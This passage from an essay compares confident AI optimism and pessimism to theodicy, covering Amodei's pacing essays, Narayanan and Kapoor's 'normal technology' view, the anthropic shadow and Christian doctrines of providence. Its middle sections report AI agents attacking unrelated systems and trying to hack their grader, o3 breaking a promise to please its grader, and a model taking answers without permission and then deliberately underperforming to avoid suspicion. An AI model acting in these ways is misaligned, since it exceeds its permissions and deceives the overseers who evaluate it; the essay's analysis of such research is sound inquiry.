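If the later failure would be ten times as bad, the measures need a better than 90% chance of preventing failure for good, and if it would be a thousand times as bad, a better than 99.9% chance. Cappelen and his co-authors doubt anyone can achieve this, because fallible people have to carry out the measures, near-perfect control is difficult, and almost any careless use of great power does damage.

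The argument is weakest in assuming that an early failure ends the danger. A climber who breaks an ankle goes home, but AI companies may repair the damage and carry on, in which case the world suffers the small failure and still faces the large one. Cappelen and colleagues consider the reply that a worse first accident would teach people more, and they answer that the argument against chalk applies again to every later climb. They think it naive to believe that only a severe accident would make people give up climbing altogether, but they have no decisive answer to someone who believes it.

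A real accident in 2026 gives some support to both sides. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt, and the incident helped convince Amodei that the industry should slow down, so a small accident can teach something. But he also warns that people can easily dismiss the incident because it did so little damage.

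The promise of later abundance resembles Adams's compensation, except that in Adams's account the compensation goes to the child who suffered. Altman concedes that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but says the world will be getting much richer. For those who lose their jobs, he offers only the prospect that people will be able to "seriously entertain new policy ideas". A translator who loses her living might therefore get help from a government one day, but he doesn't promise it. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income, which could compensate her, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". Amodei proposes progressive taxation and reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Unlike compensation in heaven, a tax or a pledge is something people can check has paid out.

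Altman's answer to the loss of jobs also resembles the appeal to hidden reasons. He predicts that, "if history is any guide", people will find "new things to do and new things to want", but he does not say what the new work will be. He suggests that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake. His argument has more evidence behind it than the theological one, because economies have replaced old jobs with new ones many times. But the machines behind those changes could do only some of the things people do, so the history may not apply to an AI system that could learn each new job as soon as somebody invented it.

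Andreessen thinks that even then, a properly free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". He infers this from David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which says that someone who is better than everybody else at everything still gains by concentrating on some tasks and paying others to do the rest. Amodei replies that this logic starts to break down if AI systems are thousands of times more productive than people. Trading with humans might no longer be worth the trouble, and wages could be very low. Suppose an AI system does in one hour what takes a person a thousand hours, and an hour of its work costs a dollar. Nobody then has a reason to pay a person more than a tenth of a cent an hour for the same work. The person can still sell their work, as Ricardo's principle implies, but cannot live on that wage.

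### Amodei's conditions

Amodei's hopes for AI are as large as Andreessen's. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes how AI might cure diseases and lift countries out of poverty "if everything goes right". Amodei thinks AI will tend to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace, because it can help both sides in a conflict. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". He suggests that people might remain valuable in an economy full of AI in some way that nobody has anticipated, but that the economy could also become exploitative. Unlike Altman, he allows that unforeseen developments could be bad as well as good, much as Morriston allowed that God's unknown reasons could count on either side.

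He also warns against talking about technology in religious terms, though he doesn't entirely avoid it. In the SSRC's *Beginning the intelligence age*, Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, quotes the closing passage of his essay, where he writes that democracy and Enlightenment values will win "if not inevitably, then at least statistically", and that AI will only bring humanity more quickly to where it "was already headed". Van Geuns groups him with Andreessen and Altman as sure that we have "everything to gain and nothing to lose". This is unfair, because he says in the same essay that most people underestimate how bad the risks could be. But she has found an inconsistency, because he cannot easily hold both that history tends towards democracy and that democracy's triumph may be unlikely.

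*The Adolescence of Technology* has a similar passage. Amodei says that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully, and he ends by saying that humanity tends to find the strength it needs "seemingly at the last minute". One reply, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, compares this strategy to relying on the luck of Inspector Clouseau. Humanity's record could reflect luck, because any civilization still here to look back has survived all its crises, however bad its odds were.

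In that January 2026 essay, Amodei also called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling for a slowdown. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers now had models they could learn from and needed time to study them.

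Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small, though never zero. In the essay, published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone it further if necessary, and would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

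Amodei's position therefore does not have the form of a theodicy. He makes no guarantee, he does not claim that the harms are necessary, and in September he told readers which events had changed his mind. People can also check the delay, at least in principle. When StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the passage about it on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and might have used the time for later stages of training anyway. Nobody can settle that from the announcement, but the outside evaluators to whom Amodei has promised the same kind of access as employees might be able to.

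Some of Amodei's claims are still hard to test. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This claim resembles the free-will reply to the problem of evil, because it attributes harm to people's choices. After any disaster, Amodei could say that somebody had made the wrong choice. To rule this out, he would have to say in advance which choices are right and how small a risk they would leave. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would convince it.

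### When a trade-off is not a theodicy

Optimists can fairly reply that delay does real harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If AI can bring such cures sooner, some people will die because of a delay. Excessive caution has held back useful technology before. Andreessen thinks the obstruction of nuclear power may be the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Amodei is more restrained, but he also lists nuclear power among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.

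Someone who counts these costs is not offering a theodicy, provided that they count the other side too. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay costs 20 million lives that new treatments would have saved, and that it lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people by an amount r. If we consider only people alive today, the delay saves lives on balance when

r × 8 billion > 20 million,

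which means when r is more than 0.25 percentage points. If r is one percentage point, the delay saves an expected 80 million lives and costs 20 million. If r is a tenth of a percentage point, it saves 8 million and still costs 20 million, so it does more harm than good.

If someone estimates r and concludes that the delay isn't worth it, others can dispute the estimate, and a higher one would change the conclusion. Andreessen leaves r out. He says that *any* deceleration leads to deaths, and never considers how many it might prevent. He may believe that r is zero, but to show this he would have to examine the risks, which he dismisses as products of the demoralization campaign.

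One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a better example of a trade-off, in defence of Anthropic's decision to keep building AI. He supposes that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance if someone else does. If so, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. He accepts a one-in-five chance of failure, and others can give reasons to doubt his figures. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", and that its racing ahead induces other companies to race too. If he is right, the 80% is too high, and Anthropic may itself be lowering the 60%.

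### Predictions of doom that explain away good news

Amodei considers prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom unhelpful for much the same reasons, and the four-part test applies equally well to pessimists' arguments. In the matching argument for doom, catastrophe is certain, and every good sign is part of how it will come about. On this view, an AI system that behaves well is hiding its real goals until it is strong enough to act on them. Proof will come only when it strikes, and until then nothing it does can count in its favour. Morriston's demonist explained away happiness in the same way.

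An example shows where this reasoning goes wrong. Suppose a system is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, and an honest system would pass a certain test 95% of the time. The table shows the probability that the system is deceptive, given the test result.

| Chance that a deceptive system passes | Probability of deception after a pass | Probability of deception after a failure |
|---|---|---|
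| 60% | 39% | 89% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 51% | 17% |

If deceptive systems fail an honesty test more often than honest ones, a pass is evidence of honesty. If both pass equally often, researchers learn nothing from the result. A pass can be evidence of deception only if deceptive systems pass more often, and in that case a failure would be reassuring. Hardly anyone who fears deception would be reassured by a failure. Pessimists can consistently say that a pass is uninformative, but then they need other evidence for their pessimism.

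They may well have some. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei himself says that models behave differently in different circumstances, so a problem might not appear during testing. He also describes the usual argument that advanced AI will learn to seek power in general, because gaining power helps with almost all of the varied tasks it is trained on. He objects that this argument relies on a hidden assumption, that the system single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complicated. *On the Adolescence of Technology* answers that the single-minded pursuit of a goal is a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. This is a disagreement about how training shapes AI systems, which researchers can study. Suspicion of a test can also lead to better tests, such as looking inside a model to see what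 it is doing, which Amodei counts among the things that determine the size of the risk.

Some pessimists also say what would reduce their worry. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed Amodei's November essay as a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate the agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

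Lifland and Amodei agree that people can make the risk very small, but disagree about how long that will take. Lifland does not believe that researchers will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two.

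## AI optimism that rests on evidence

Optimists about AI can expect a good outcome without promising one. They can base that expectation on what people have achieved with earlier technologies or on how AI systems behave in tests. Their confidence should depend on how strong that evidence is, and they can lower it if the evidence gets worse.

### What a techno-optimist has to defend

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines the view as the belief that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He thinks an argument for it needs four premises:

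- A facts premise describes the world as it is or probably will be.
- A values premise gives the standards for judging those facts, such as life expectancy or equality.
- An evaluation premise holds that, by those standards, good probably prevails.
- A technology premise gives technology a key role in that result.

Someone who predicts that AI will cure cancer by 2040 has supplied only part of the facts premise. She still has to say what else will have happened by then, for example to jobs and democracy, and explain how much each change matters and why the good ones outweigh the bad. Leibniz could skip most of this work because he inferred from God's character that the evaluation must be favourable.

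Danaher deliberately defines optimism as more than a belief in improvement. If life is mostly bad and everyone gets an extra ice cream each week, things have improved, but nobody has much reason for optimism. Peter Königs replies that techno-optimists need only believe that technology makes the world better, whether or not the result is a good world. His definition may be closer to what many enthusiasts mean, but Danaher's is more useful for a comparison with providence, because believers in providence expect a good end, not just a better one than they might have had.

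Danaher then considers the objection that growth will exhaust the earth's resources. Optimists answer that manufacturers learn to use less, and cite the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. Critics reply that total use can still rise if people buy enough cans. Another objection is that inventors also produce things like the nuclear bomb. Danaher accepts that technology alone is no ground for optimism, because people need institutions that pick out the beneficial ideas. Existing institutions do this imperfectly, because markets select profitable ideas and democracies select ideas that please a majority, and these don't always help people flourish in the long run.

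The objection Danaher takes most seriously is that nobody knows enough about future technology to be optimistic about it. He considers this "in a sense, unassailable", but says it counts equally against pessimism. He therefore defends only a modest optimism. He thinks it is at least possible, and perhaps probable, that technology will help good to prevail, but that this depends on people choosing the right goals and building the right institutions. In his view, people should cultivate the belief that they can succeed, and act on it, because believing it makes them more likely to try.

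This position has none of the four features of a theodicy. It is close to Amodei's position, which the Transformer article *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes as a hope that depends on better safeguards, more research, bold economic policy and "a bit of luck".

Danaher supports the link between belief and success with psychological studies. Patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and looked after themselves more carefully. But a patient controls much of her own behaviour, whereas the outcome of AI depends heavily on a few companies and governments. Even if hope raises the chance of success, the increase could be from 5% to 6% or from 90% to 91%. Danaher's argument gives people a reason to try, but they need other evidence to estimate their chances.

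### Eighty years of survival

Humanity has survived about 80 years with nuclear weapons, and optimists can take this as one piece of evidence that we handle dangerous inventions tolerably well. If we assume for simplicity that the risk of extinction was the same each year, and call it r, the chance of surviving 80 years is (1 − r)^80.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving 80 years |
|---|---|
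| 10% | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.45 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 0.01% | 0.99 |

Survival is strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, since at that rate we would almost certainly be dead. But it barely distinguishes between lower risks. The chance of surviving this long is 0.99 if the yearly risk is 0.01% and 0.45 if it is 1%, so survival favours the lower risk by about 2.2 to 1. Someone who began by thinking these two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 69%, while someone who began by thinking the higher one ten times as likely should still think it four or five times as likely. Survival alone would favour the lower risk by 100 to 1 only after about 460 years.

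A yearly risk of 1% is very high, because it would give humanity less than a 50% chance of lasting another 80 years. The record since 1945 could therefore reflect either great safety or a good deal of luck.

### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers think that even this modest inference is a mistake, because nobody would be around to look back if humanity had died out. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. The shadow in the title is the set of histories that nobody could observe.

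They illustrate this with supervolcanoes. Suppose that in each period of history there is a 50% chance of an eruption, and that nine out of ten eruptions kill everyone. A period then has a 0.5 chance of passing without an eruption and a 0.05 chance of including one that people survive. Of the periods that people survive, only 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, include an eruption. Survivors who took that frequency for the true chance would underestimate the risk by a factor of 5.5.

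Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. The arithmetic starts with a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors would see, but real survivors want to estimate that chance from what they have seen. They should also take into account that they would probably not have survived this long if eruptions were very common.

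Suppose people have lived through 22 periods, two of which had an eruption. A chance of 1 in 11 per period makes this history about 5,000 times as probable as a chance of 1 in 2 does. The chance of surviving two eruptions is the same in either case, so it cancels out of the comparison. The survivors should therefore trust the frequency in their records.

Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the earth's geology. She would exist whatever happened here, so she can treat our long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on earth, can know everything she knows. He differs only in knowing that he is Jack, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

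Defenders of the anthropic shadow might compare Jack to someone fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only large fish, but her catch is no evidence of whether the pond has small ones. Thomas answers that this comparison assumes the size of the holes is unrelated to the size of the fish in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the large holes would be good evidence that the pond contained no small fish. Jack's existence resembles the designed net, because he is much more likely to exist if fatal eruptions are rare.

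Thomas's argument depends on the principle that, in ordinary cases, people should match their confidence to the known chances without first asking how many observers each outcome would produce. Some philosophers dispute this principle, but it seems right to me for volcanoes. It also answers the objection that every civilization still around has a perfect record of survival. Such a record is still evidence of low risk, because civilizations that face high risks seldom get one.

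The same reasoning gives much stronger results over longer periods. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. Thomas reports a calculation that surviving this long is a million times more likely if the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. But that estimate covers only natural dangers such as asteroids. For new kinds of catastrophe caused by technologies that don't exist yet, Thomas says that "we don't have much to go on".

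### Are earlier tools a fair comparison?

Autonomous AI is one of these new dangers, so an optimist can't simply extend the figures from the last 80 years. She needs a broader claim, for example that people have usually learned to control powerful technologies and will do so again. That claim is reasonable only if AI is similar enough to electricity, cars and nuclear power.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that optimists too quickly infer from gradual impacts that AI belongs with past technologies. A new species could also spread gradually. Danaher mostly treats technology as a set of tools but allows that AI may be better described as a substitute for human agency. In *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark (2025) reports a stronger version of the worry, that AI systems will ultimately take power from people instead of giving it to them.

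Earlier technologies are a better guide to how quickly organizations will adopt AI than to how an AI system will behave when it can pursue a task by itself. Hospitals will probably take years to reorganize around AI, as factories did with electricity, because people are slow to change their habits. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to, but an AI system can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

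In the Hugging Face incident, which *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) dates to July 2026, OpenAI's agents acted in ways that ordinary tools do not. Optimists therefore need evidence about AI systems themselves, although the incident doesn't show that such agents are uncontrollable.

### The case that alignment is tractable

In the 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that developers have ways to control AI systems that no parent or government has to control people. Developers can inspect and change every number in a neural network, and they can train it by directly adjusting the numbers that produced a bad answer. Nobody can do this to a human brain, yet most children grow up with roughly decent values.

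David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* addresses the fear that an AI system might pretend to share its developers' goals until it could safely pursue its own. Such a system would have to understand that it was in training and care about what happened afterwards. Wheaton argues that language models, because they learn from a great deal of human writing, should come to understand what developers want before they have strong or long-term goals of their own. Training could then attach their motivation to a goal they already understand, and they would have no rival goal to hide.

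This was a reasonable argument about systems that did not yet exist. If it is right, deception of this kind will be rare, but training could still go wrong in other ways. For example, a model could understand the intended goal perfectly but learn to pursue something else that earned the same rewards.

The most developed successor to these arguments holds that people can keep control even of AI systems that are not fully aligned, so it depends much less on giving those systems good goals.

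### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies, professions and laws change slowly.

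Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. Yudkowsky and others who expect superintelligence assume that very capable systems will gain power, so they rely on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop such systems from gaining power, using methods from cybersecurity and engineering. An operator can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor its actions, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit.

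They also expect market forces to help, and cite self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. But they concede that markets worked less well for social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. They suspect some uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others social media, so regulation is also necessary.

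Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put the paperclip machine in charge of anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might steal them from the shop, and its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with a factory. If a more sophisticated system deceived its testers, they would treat this as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Defenders can look inside the system and use other AI systems to help detect the deception.

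They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Later observations effectively ruled out an impact. But a risk that is speculative in this sense can still be large, and treating the 2% as zero before those observations would have been irresponsible.

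The essay aims to describe the median outcome and does not estimate probabilities, so it offers no guarantee against catastrophe. If the median outcome is manageable, the chance of catastrophe is below 50%, but it could be 1% or 30%. The essay also leaves out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry might weaken many of the safeguards it relies on. In slides for a talk with the same title, Narayanan sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track."

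### How the authors have updated their view

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) restates the thesis that the benefits and risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. It also says that controlling AI without aligning it does not seem "particularly hard". The July 2026 incident makes both claims harder to defend. The agents hacked another company while a grader was evaluating them, so even testing a system can cause harm if the controls around it are poor. A supporter could answer that OpenAI should have used better controls, and that the necessary methods already exist. That may be true, but safety then depends on companies using those methods.

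In October 2026 Narayanan was still defending the main comparison, between AI and past revolutionary technologies. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduces his view as the claim that they are similar enough for the past to guide us.

A month later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They describe alignment as only one of a broad set of defences, and think the most neglected is resilience, the ability of institutions to cope with harms that nobody prevented.

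They now plan regular tests for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but they think it lags far behind on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the research papers that leading AI agents had written. Such results can go out of date quickly, so the tests are worth repeating.

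### Models that aim to please the grader

A July 2026 experiment weakens the assumption that good behaviour in training shows that a system has learned the right goal. Developers often improve language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether this training teaches a model to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards.

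A model that follows its grader is hard to tell apart from one that follows its developer's leadership, because the two usually behave the same way. To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the second copy's implied the reverse. Each copy then had to break a promise to its supervisor to finish its task. The first copy would break the promise more often if the model followed the grader, and the second would if it followed the leadership.

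They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more responsive to the grader's supposed wishes, and it often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. On 14 coding tests, models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied by test. In a separate experiment, the researchers examined a model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

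These results bear on Wheaton's argument because the later o3 could recognize what its developers wanted and still do something else. Understanding the intended goal therefore isn't enough to make a model pursue it. But the results don't show the long-term scheming that Wheaton considered unlikely, since a model might seek the grader's approval without any plan for the future.

The experiment is a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the paperclip robot. Trials in a shop would expose a robot that took orders too literally, but not one that worked out what the testers wanted and gave it to them. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

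Optimists can point out that o3 had received no safety training at this stage, so the released model may have behaved better, and that the researchers found and measured the problem, as one would expect if deception is an engineering problem. Both points are fair, but safety training also uses graders, and Højmark and colleagues warn that it might only teach a reward-seeking model more about what graders reward in particular situations.

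### Warnings from inside the industry

Some of the gloomiest predictions come from people who have worked at the leading companies. Barrett mentions a former Anthropic employee who claimed that the company's products could destroy humankind by 2030. Someone in that position may have seen systems that outside critics have not, so the warning deserves some weight. But one person's prediction is weak evidence unless that person also reports the observations behind it.

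Barrett suspects that chief executives talk about apocalypse to draw attention away from other matters. That is a reason to discount some public warnings, but it applies less to someone who has left the company. It also can't explain the o3 results, which are measurements of a model's behaviour.

### What would change each side's mind?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Their original essay also predicts that AI will not do much better than trained people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test both predictions. If AI clearly did much better at both tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to give up an important part of their case that human abilities can keep pace.

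They are less willing to change their views in response to general AI progress. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that a new breakthrough "shouldn't cause you to be more skeptical" of their views, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology. This is consistent with their argument, but it means they should say which events outside the laboratory would count against it. Two good candidates are companies quickly handing important decisions to AI with little oversight, and an AI system doing serious harm despite the monitoring and access limits they recommend.

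The most damaging result for people who think alignment is tractable would be if the o3 experiment were repeated on finished models and they still sided with the grader after the best available safety training, with newer models doing so more than older ones. It would then be hard to maintain that training usually produces the intended goals.

Pessimists should be prepared to accept the opposite result. Suppose researchers gave finished models opposite beliefs about the grader and found that the 78-point difference had shrunk almost to nothing, that it stayed small as models became more capable, and that examining the models' internal workings supported the same conclusion. A pessimist could reasonably ask whether the models had really absorbed the false beliefs. Researchers could check this by including models they knew to be reward-seeking. If the method still identified those models, the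 pessimist would have good reason to lower her estimate of the danger.

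## What trust in providence implies about AI catastrophe

Test results are evidence about AI for both believers and unbelievers, but a believer may also think that God's care for the world limits how badly AI can turn out. Whether God's care sets such a limit depends on how God governs the world, which theologians dispute, and on whether God has promised anything specific. Human extinction is the outcome that believers have most reason to think God would prevent.

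### Four doctrines of providence

Thomas Aquinas held that God plans everything but carries out much of the plan through creatures. When a doctor cures a patient, both God and the doctor bring about the cure, because God gives creatures real causal power. These causes can fail, and Aquinas thought God willed some events to be contingent, meaning they could have gone otherwise. He also thought that whoever governs the whole will permit defects in the parts. His examples were that lions could not live if no animals died, and that martyrs could not show patience without tyrants.

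On this view, God could bring AI to a good end through careful engineers and officials, but careless ones could cause a disaster, as careless doctors do. Aquinas expected human generations to continue until the number of people God has chosen for heaven is complete, so humanity could not die out before then. His followers can infer that extinction would not defeat God's plan. But Aquinas also held that only God knows the number, so they can't rule out extinction this century.

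The Protestant reformer John Calvin thought that God ordains every event. He wrote in his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* that no drop of rain falls without God's command, and that if robbers kill a merchant who has strayed from his companions in a forest, God has decreed that too. A Calvinist can therefore be certain that AI will do what God has ordained, but God has not revealed what that is. It could be human extinction or a cure for cancer, so the doctrine is as compatible with a 1% risk of extinction as with a 50% risk.

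Open theists, who set out their position in *The Openness of God* (1994), believe that God knows everything there is to know, but that the future is partly unsettled because there is no fact yet about what people will freely choose. Such a God takes risks and may not know whether the builders of AI will be careful, but can still intervene. In 1884 the American philosopher William James compared such a God to a chess master playing a novice. The master cannot foresee the novice's moves, but he can answer any of them and is sure to win. For an open theist, whether God would allow extinction depends on whether it would defeat God's purpose. If that purpose is to give people eternal life, a God who can raise the dead could still achieve it after everyone had died.

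Process theologians, who draw on the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, believe that all creatures have some power of their own, which God cannot override. God can only persuade, by drawing each creature towards the best possibility open to it. David Ray Griffin, a leading process theologian, argued that creatures capable of great good must also be capable of great harm. On this view, God might draw an AI developer towards caution but could not stop a reckless one from pressing ahead. Of the four doctrines, only this one implies that God could do everything possible to prevent extinction and still fail.

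None of them alone rules out extinction. The first three describe a God who could prevent it, but a believer who accepts one of these still needs a reason to think God would.

### The worst that God has already permitted

God's goodness is the most obvious reason to expect God to prevent an AI catastrophe, but it does not rule one out. A God who had good reason to permit the plagues and genocides of the past may have good reason to permit another catastrophe as bad, and AI could cause it. To rule out something worse, such as extinction, a believer would have to know that God permits catastrophes as bad as the worst so far but none as bad as extinction.

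Even if God permits only disasters on the scale of past ones, an AI catastrophe could kill a great many people. The Black Death killed between 75 and 200 million people when the world's population was perhaps 450 million. The same share of today's 8 billion would be between 1.3 and 3.6 billion. If God limits the number of deaths rather than the share of the population, the precedent covers at most 200 million. But nothing in the doctrine of God's goodness explains why he would set the limit in either way.

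A believer cannot learn from history how much horror God would permit, because each catastrophe shows only that he permits at least that much. Someone with a threshold like the one Yudkowsky grew up with would have had to raise it several times in the twentieth century. Anyone who reads Genesis as history has even less basis for assuming a low threshold, since God's flood killed everyone except Noah and seven members of his family.

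Believers can reply that extinction differs in kind from earlier catastrophes, which all left survivors who could rebuild and raise children. If God permits evil for the sake of what humanity becomes through its history, an early end to that history might waste the suffering that came before it. This reply is reasonable for some theodicies. Soul-making needs people with characters to form, so it gives God a reason to keep them alive. But Hick thought that soul-making continues after death, and on Adams's view, God could compensate the last generation after death as easily as any other. A theodicy therefore gives less reason to expect God to preserve life on earth the more it relies on heaven.

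### Does scripture promise that humanity will survive?

A specific promise could rule out extinction even though God's goodness alone does not. The usual candidates come from the end of the flood story. In Genesis 8:21–22, God resolves never again to destroy every living creature as he has done, and says that seedtime and harvest will continue as long as the earth endures. In Genesis 9:11, he promises that a flood will never again destroy all life.

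John Shimkus, a Republican congressman from Illinois, read the first passage aloud at a 2009 hearing on climate change. He concluded that the earth would end only when God decided, and that human beings would not destroy it. This goes beyond the text, because God promises not to repeat something God did, but doesn't promise to stop people from doing it to themselves. The second passage covers only floods, and the promise of harvests holds only as long as the earth lasts.

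Ancient readers noticed some of these gaps. In the Talmud, frightened kings ask the prophet Balaam whether God is sending another flood. He tells them that God has sworn not to. They ask whether it might be a flood of fire, and he answers that God has sworn not to destroy all flesh. In the New Testament, 2 Peter is less reassuring and says that God is reserving the present heavens and earth for fire. Even Balaam's generous reading concerns a disaster sent by God, so it would not clearly cover one caused by AI.

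Christian beliefs about the end times offer better support. Paul tells the Thessalonians that some believers will still be alive when Christ returns. In Matthew 24:22, Jesus says that nobody would survive the final troubles if those days were not cut short. A Christian who takes these passages as literal predictions has a reason to think that humanity will not die out before Christ's return. But Jesus also says in the same chapter that no one knows when the end will come, so it might come soon. Matthew 24:22 also suggests that humanity could come very close to extinction first.

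The philosopher Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, finds many more biblical passages that point to a grim end than to a boundless future on earth. He cites Revelation 20, in which the nations gather for battle shortly before earth and heaven disappear. He takes this and similar visions to indicate that people will exterminate themselves, but that reading of Revelation 20 is doubtful because fire from heaven consumes the armies. His main argument, which does not depend on this reading, is that if all the misery we know of is compatible with providence, it must at least be possible that God would let us go extinct.

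Few believers can be completely certain of a disputed reading, and a small doubt matters when the danger is large. Suppose a Christian is 90% confident that scripture promises human survival, and thinks that without such a promise AI would have a 10% chance of causing extinction. Then

P(extinction) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The promise has reduced the risk from 10% to 1%, but a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A promise that humanity will survive also doesn't lower the risk of disasters that leave survivors. If this Christian thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill half of humanity, that chance is still 10%.

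### Extinction as a moral failure

Riedener mainly asks how much Christians should do to prevent human extinction. His paper, which became the book chapter *Human extinction from a Thomist perspective* (2022), draws three arguments from Aquinas. These arguments apply when people wipe themselves out and no other intelligence replaces them.

The first argument comes from natural law, the idea that people can learn what God wants of them from the inclinations God has given them. One of these inclinations is to have and raise children. Aquinas allowed individuals to stay celibate but thought humanity as a whole had a duty to reproduce. If people drove themselves extinct, they would permanently fail in that duty and in every other human purpose on earth.

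The second consideration is pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest of sins because a proud person reaches for what belongs to God. People who died through a technology they could not control would have overestimated their own power. They would also have made a decision about life and death on a scale that only God has the right to make. Riedener imagines a future in which 10 billion people at a time live good hundred-year lives for another billion years. Extinction this century would prevent those 100 million billion lives.

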